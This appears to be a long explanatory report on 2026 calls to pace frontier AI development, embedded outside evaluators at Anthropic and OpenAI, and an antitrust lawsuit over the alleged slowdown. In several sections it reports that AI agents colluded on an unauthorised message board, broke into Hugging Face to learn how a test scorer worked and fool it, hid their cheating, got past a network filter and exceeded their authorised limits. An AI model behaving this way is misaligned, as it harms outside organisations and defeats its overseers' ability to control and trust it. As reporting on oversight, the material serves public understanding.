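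Mutual tests of public models reveal almost nothing about how a company trained a model or how soon it will finish the next one. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models in June and early July 2025 but had no chance to test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched to replace them in early August. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, delays in detection can undermine pacing, and tests that begin after release do not shorten those delays.

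The tests also miss models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so the agreement that the companies discussed in 2026 would not have covered them. Testing before release would help, but it would show a competitor how good the next product was in time to respond. Embedded evaluators could avoid that problem and see more. Anthropic says they will be able to watch training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company would need reliable information about a rival's training runs and computing use to check that the rival had slowed down, and testing a finished model cannot provide that information.

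## The 2026 call to slow the frontier

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported slower AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work that year, but each acted alone, and neither is known to have made its restraint depend on a rival's.

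### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had set the agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, and hundreds of others built on its work to obtain data and seek deeper access.

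*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Most of them ran on an unreleased internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

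The agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, to pass a test, and nothing in these findings suggests that they set out to harm it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, but not the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI separately disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. According to The Indian Express, the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps.

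Anthropic had similar but less severe problems. It disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These incidents gave rival companies common evidence of the danger.

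### The employees' statement

That same month, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

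The statement had 1,171 signatures in late July and later passed 1,300. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*).

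The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down, and that nobody has the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. They did not claim that a company cannot slow down alone, but some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Common knowledge would help if the race is a stag hunt, but the signatories could not bind their employers.

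Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, point out that the request depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They consider the first two uncertain but favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

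Anthropic had already raised the idea in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, suggested a temporary slowdown. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The employees' statement also required little of its signers, but it is better evidence than a single company's blog post because senior researchers at several competing companies agreed on the same text.

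### Amodei's plan of 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face attack, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, which METR's investigators did not test.

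He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who would act | What it would verify or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, on its own if necessary | Verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democracies, with government support where the law requires it | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
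| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, with authoritarian governments | Begin with bans on narrow dangerous uses, and perhaps later limit recursive self-improvement |

The first step would give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and let them examine training as well as finished models. This would not slow anyone down, but Amodei considers it essential for verifying any promise to slow down. For example, if Anthropic promised to run a certain safety check before every large training run, an evaluator could look at the records and ask the engineers whether they had done it, so rivals would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.

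The second step contains the actual limits. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" because antitrust law may forbid them without a waiver. He also wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, because laws take time. The third step would allow a longer slowdown, since he did not want democracies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

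When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because companies could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was, he wrote, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers can study it and test remedies. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Companies could also use the time to operate more carefully, test models more thoroughly and learn more about how the models work inside.

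This argument is convincing within limits, since researchers can't study a fault that no model yet has. But it could also count against a long delay. If researchers couldn't learn about the models of 2026 by studying the weaker models of 2023, they may not be able to learn about much more capable successors by studying today's. Amodei's case for a slowdown therefore depends on lessons from current models applying to later ones. It also depends on companies moving people and computing to safety work during the delay, which a limit on capabilities alone would not ensure.

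### How rivals responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk posted first, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman followed ninety minutes later and Hassabis that evening. But Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without a cartel. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Huang disagreed with the call. All five companies in the table later signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation, as did Anthropic (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

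| Company | Words | Commitments | Acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman: "we need to pace the frontier" (12 September) | Employee-like access for evaluators (12 September, following Anthropic); White House accord (29 September) | Paused training (August and September, unilateral); shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September, unilateral); appointed four evaluators (16 November) |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: "the direction is correct" (12 September) | White House accord (29 September) | Google released four Gemini 4 models (by 18 November); no known delay |
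| xAI | Musk: "Dario is right" (12 September) | White House accord (29 September) | No known delay |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown (15 September) | White House accord (29 September) | Delayed a Muse model (disclosed 15 September, unilateral) |
| Nvidia | Huang disagreed with the call (reported in November) | White House accord (29 September) | No known delay; it mainly supplies chips to the others |

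Only OpenAI's pledge on evaluators clearly followed a rival's, and even that was not conditional, since Altman did not say that OpenAI would withdraw evaluators' access if Anthropic did. He said that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Meta slowed down at least once, delaying its Muse AI launch, while opposing a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns and used the delay to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down together. Hassabis, by contrast, called Amodei's essay the right path forward, with details still to settle, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that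 Google DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown and that Google's leaders continued to emphasise acceleration. Both accounts can be true if Hassabis was giving his own opinion. Google's releases are consistent with Outlook India's report. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything.

The endorsements also had political value. With an election less than two months away, Berkowitz thought that a public commitment to put safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said refusing would show that they only wanted rules that favoured them.

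### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had begun to slow some of its work before Amodei published his plan. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

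OpenAI paused training again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it is unclear when it did.

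On 28 September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

These were real sacrifices, and they show that a leading developer will stop training when its own models misbehave, but not that it will stop because a rival has. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google followed with Gemini releases in October and November.

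### Anthropic's delays and its faster progress

Anthropic also held back work more than once in 2026. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, though it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, two months later. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

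On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

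Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker noted that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October. The delay therefore looks less like a response to the later essay, but Anthropic had also given a security reason for it before the public argument began. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready to train in November anyway.

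Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei, its head, was calling for a slowdown. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training data, computing records and unreleased models' results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

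If the central estimate is right, Anthropic now loses about as much progress from a six-week delay as it would have lost from a 12-week delay two years ago. But the delay applies only to pretraining the next model, and researchers can keep improving existing ones. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

The findings may also mean that Anthropic's own policy applies. The company said in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators, thinks the company already meets it, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is her own reading of her colleagues' report, not a formal finding by METR or Anthropic.

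Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. Rivals would have to do the same under any agreement to slow down, since no company will show competitors its research. METR's study suggests that a trusted outsider can estimate a company's speed if given inside access, but an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3 times is too rough to enforce a precise limit.

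### Embedded evaluators in practice

The first step of Amodei's plan is the furthest along. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

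People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the sources' account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

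OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms, and the table combines them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
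| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
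| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of tests that OpenAI runs on its models' alignment | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face in October.

Less is known about whether the developers pay their evaluators. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, as is its standard policy. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August, so it can afford to work without fees. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three organisations. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and he notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and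 that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic says that its evaluators must not hold a stake in the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to an employee's. The largest gap is the model's architecture, or design, which Anthropic withholds because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will usually try to share such details when a question requires them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

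OpenAI's arrangement falls much further short. Its evaluators get some of what its researchers use, including source code and unfinished models. But Mowshowitz reports that they can't see the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff and are on short pilots. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the main job that Amodei had given embedded evaluators. OpenAI says the pilots meet its obligations under the White House accord. That may be true, but Altman had promised more in September. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three researchers, who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, consider the new terms a retreat from the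 pledge.

Companies do have secrets to protect. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Yet evaluators who depend on a company's permission may soften their criticism to keep it. METR and Redwood admitted that, while drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, but said they stood by their findings.

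METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the nearest thing the industry has to a common inspector. It still can't simply compare the two, because its team at Anthropic is sealed off even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and its work at OpenAI covers a single training run. If OpenAI promised to slow down on condition that Anthropic did, METR might be able to tell OpenAI whether Anthropic had slowed down, but it could not yet tell Anthropic whether OpenAI had.

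### Five principles for a law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five principles. Anthropic already follows a voluntary version of most of them. The table draws on his outline and on the details in Freedom Bunker.

| Principle | What Amodei wants | What Anthropic has done alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment before every frontier training run | Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off assessments before more powerful runs |
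| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release | It has held back general releases until it detects misuse better |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside every frontier developer, like bank supervisors | It has given METR employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build others | It waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Progress slow enough for safety work to keep up | It has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

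The speed limit, the most original of the five, would make developers wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

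The wait limits how often developers can use a new model to build the next one. If building each model requires using the previous one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 90-day wait about four, even if training takes no time. The rule would not limit how much better each generation is. Developers could also keep using older models during the wait, so it would slow them less at first than those numbers suggest. Anthropic finished its last three models only a month or two apart, so with a wait of 60 to 90 days, its researchers would often be using a model one generation behind the newest.

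A legally required wait would bind rivals too, which makes it easier for a company to accept than a voluntary one. It would also need enforcement inside the company, because outsiders can't see which model an engineer is using. Embedded evaluators could check, but they would first need a definition of a model that "advances the frontier", and a developer in a hurry could argue that its latest model does not.

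Opponents object to the rule for different reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei worries about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. Others saw the rule as an attempt to make competitors wait while Anthropic caught up. A 60- to 90-day wait could use up much of a leading company's advantage, so the leader has reason to resist it and companies that are behind have reason to support it. *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional before the proposal by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a narrower argument. It supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against the ordinary use of AI in AI research, which would harm growth and national security. A waiting period is milder than a ban,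 but it would also restrict that ordinary use.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the plan. Like Amodei, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with that law. But he doubts that the first three principles would have much force.

He thinks a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another of its own. He also argues that the major developers already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He says embedded evaluators have not fully received the employee-like access they were promised. The power to block releases would partly address his point about testing, but Congress would still have to decide what counts as failure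 and who judges it.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei never explains why he thinks careful companies can build AI safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to trust that the company would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, since two of Amodei's objections to a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible, would still apply.

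Amodei is not known to have replied. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause without China. If Amodei opposes even a universal pause, his rivals cannot count on him to agree to more than a slowdown.

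## The antitrust lawsuit over the call to slow down

Six days after Amodei called for slower AI development, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to it. On the public evidence, the customers will struggle to prove such an agreement. But their case points to a problem with coordinated slowdowns, which work best if rivals make clear promises to hold back and can check that the others keep them. Antitrust law treats such promises between rivals most harshly.

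### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A company that acts alone does not break section 1, however long it delays a product.

An agreement can be unwritten or public, but rivals do not make one merely by behaving alike. In a 2015 case about text message prices, Judge Richard Posner, quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, wrote that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", provided it does not communicate with them about it.

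Courts condemn some kinds of agreements outright, or per se, without considering any justification. Holland & Knight, another law firm, puts price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI and Google agreed to charge $25 a month for their chatbots, a court would condemn the agreement even if $25 were a fair price. If they developed a shared test for biological dangers, the court would ask what good the test did and whether it weakened competition.

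A joint pause looks like an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court that took this view would hold the pause illegal per se. Felstead adds that safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

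Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. Harm to outsiders does little to distinguish AI from engineering, since a badly designed bridge also kills people outside the contract. A stronger distinction is that the engineers banned bidding on every project, dangerous or not, whereas AI developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a particular test.

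The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and that the Act can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual loss. A plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case normally receives three times that loss. If an unlawful agreement cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, their loss would be $120 million. The companies would normally owe $360 million, but only $120 million if the Act's limit applied.

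The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings, so it could protect a joint project to test models for dangerous abilities. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, and a joint pause would probably be such an agreement.

### The subscribers' complaint

The four plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent the millions of paying subscribers in the United States, but the case remains a proposed class action unless a judge approves the class.

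Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' public replies that day as acceptance. The complaint also alleges that the coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several developers signed the statement on pacing. The statement is weaker evidence of an agreement because its signers were individuals asking the government to act, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts.

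The plaintiffs allege that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been if the companies had kept competing. Huamani reports that they object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself. They accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But in a passage quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that rivals may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

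The plaintiffs don't dismiss the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control its safety.

### Can replies to an essay be an agreement?

Posner's rule covers firms that act alike without communicating, so it doesn't fully protect these companies. Amodei and his rivals communicated publicly about the pace of development. The case therefore depends on whether they committed themselves to anything.

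Altman's one clear promise concerned independent evaluators with employee-like access. In the text published by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), he called them a great idea and added that "we will do the same". That sounds like acceptance of a measure that doesn't restrict anyone's output and that, as Holland & Knight points out, a company can adopt without coordinating with competitors. On the slowdown itself, Altman said only that he agreed it was needed. Musk and Hassabis approved of the essay without promising anything.

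The essay also set no terms that a rival could accept, such as how much each company should slow down, when it should start, or what would happen if one of them cheated. Amodei asked for government permission to hold some of the necessary conversations, which suggests he thought the companies had not yet held them. The plaintiffs could answer that he knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

In June, Anthropic had come closer to making an offer. According to Felstead, it said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A rival could meet that condition, but none is known to have told Anthropic that it would.

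Courts can also infer an agreement from what companies do. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the court relied on claims that the hotels had exchanged private data, largely followed the software's recommendations and acted against their individual interests. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, though the allegations and arguments differed.

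The AI companies' conduct doesn't fit well with an agreement to slow down. OpenAI first paused training before the essay appeared, and Anthropic released a new model two days after the incident behind OpenAI's second pause. Companies with a working agreement would have slowed down together. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence for the plaintiffs, since it was costly and no incident had caused it. But OpenAI and Google released new flagship models that month.

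On the public record, the replies look like a shared opinion and one copied safety measure. Private messages could change that. If the companies fail to get the case dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which would show whether executives discussed the pace of development before or after they posted.

### Proving harm

Even if the companies did agree, the subscribers must show that the agreement hurt them. Consumers who claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation failed on a similar point. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

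The AI subscribers would have to show that a better ChatGPT or Claude would have existed without the alleged agreement. They sued after six days, which was too soon for a slowdown in research to affect a product. Later events don't help them much, since Anthropic cut its prices in November and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The plaintiffs' best example of a lost product is probably GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September. But OpenAI can say that Astra failed the company's own tests and that it would have held the model back whatever its rivals did.

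xAI's known defence is procedural. It asked the judge to separate its part of the case and tried to invoke arbitration, a private process that many consumer contracts require in place of a lawsuit. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate xAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

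For now, that leaves all four companies in one case, but it is little indication of whether the plaintiffs will win. In a separate case that ChatGPT users brought against Microsoft, a California federal judge also refused to send the dispute to arbitration but threw out the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. There is no sign yet of a ruling on whether the AI developers made an agreement or harmed their customers.

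### Legal risk at the four levels of cooperation

The four levels of cooperation carry very different legal risks. The ratings in the table are rough and draw mainly on Felstead and Holland & Knight.

| Level of cooperation | How a court would probably judge it | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing warnings about threats | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cybersecurity warnings | Low | Adding prices, release dates or product plans |
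| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, perhaps with protection for joint research | Low to moderate | Giving rivals access to unreleased models |
| Common standards that someone checks | Rule of reason | Moderate | Rules that delay everyone's releases or shut out smaller rivals |
| A joint limit on pace | Possibly illegal per se | High | Binding promises and penalties for breaking them |

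The exemption in the first row comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Felstead says allows competitors to exchange warnings about cyber threats and defences against them. It might cover sharing prompts that make a model write malware. It is less likely to cover a warning that a new model can help design a virus, because that is a biological danger.

The line between a standard and a slowdown is not always clear. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself must pass certain alignment tests before its developer may continue. This is a safety standard, but if nobody can pass the tests for a year, it also stops the whole industry. The firm adds that wording matters, because a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would look much better in court than a promise to slow down together.

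Felstead applies similar reasoning to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Suppose one of Google's models fails a test for biological weapons. Google pauses work on it and notifies OpenAI and Anthropic, which pause work on similar models. The companies investigate the danger and resume when they can meet an agreed safety threshold. The legal risk depends on what binds them:

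- **Each company decides for itself whether to pause.** This carries little risk, but also gives rivals little reason to trust each other.
- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.** This is easier to defend, although a failure by Google's model would still stop OpenAI's work.
- **The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other.** A court might condemn this per se.

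Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would let real companies respond to each other as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Felstead observes that the same features would prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. He also notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly keep its old promise to assist a safer rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might create an unlawful agreement to limit output.

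### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between companies "or at least enable" them to talk. It would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to join the discussions. An antitrust waiver is a government assurance that it will not prosecute a specified kind of cooperation between competitors. Miller (2026), writing in the legal news service Law360, interprets Amodei as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

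Others think safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI could begin without one. According to Legal 500, two former officials known for strict enforcement agree that companies can collaborate on safety without an exemption: Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

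The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees with the former officials about joint testing and warnings but disagrees about slowing innovation, where it considers the rule of reason a fragile defence. It says a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a waiver to test each other's models, and did so without one in 2025, but they probably would need legal protection to agree, for example, that neither will start a large training run before June.

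Supporters of clearer rules reply that uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. Anthropic has said that clarity about antitrust law would help determine how developers can work together on standards. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Felstead's suggestion that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. That is possible, but each company already had a sufficient commercial reason to hide its next product from its closest rival. A stronger argument for clearer rules is that a company's lawyers will fear years of litigation even if they expect to win.

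A waiver from the Justice Department would not remove that fear. The department can promise not to prosecute, but Felstead notes that such a promise does not bind state attorneys general. Private plaintiffs can also sue. A waiver issued in August would therefore not have prevented the subscribers from filing their case in September, though it might have helped the companies defend themselves.

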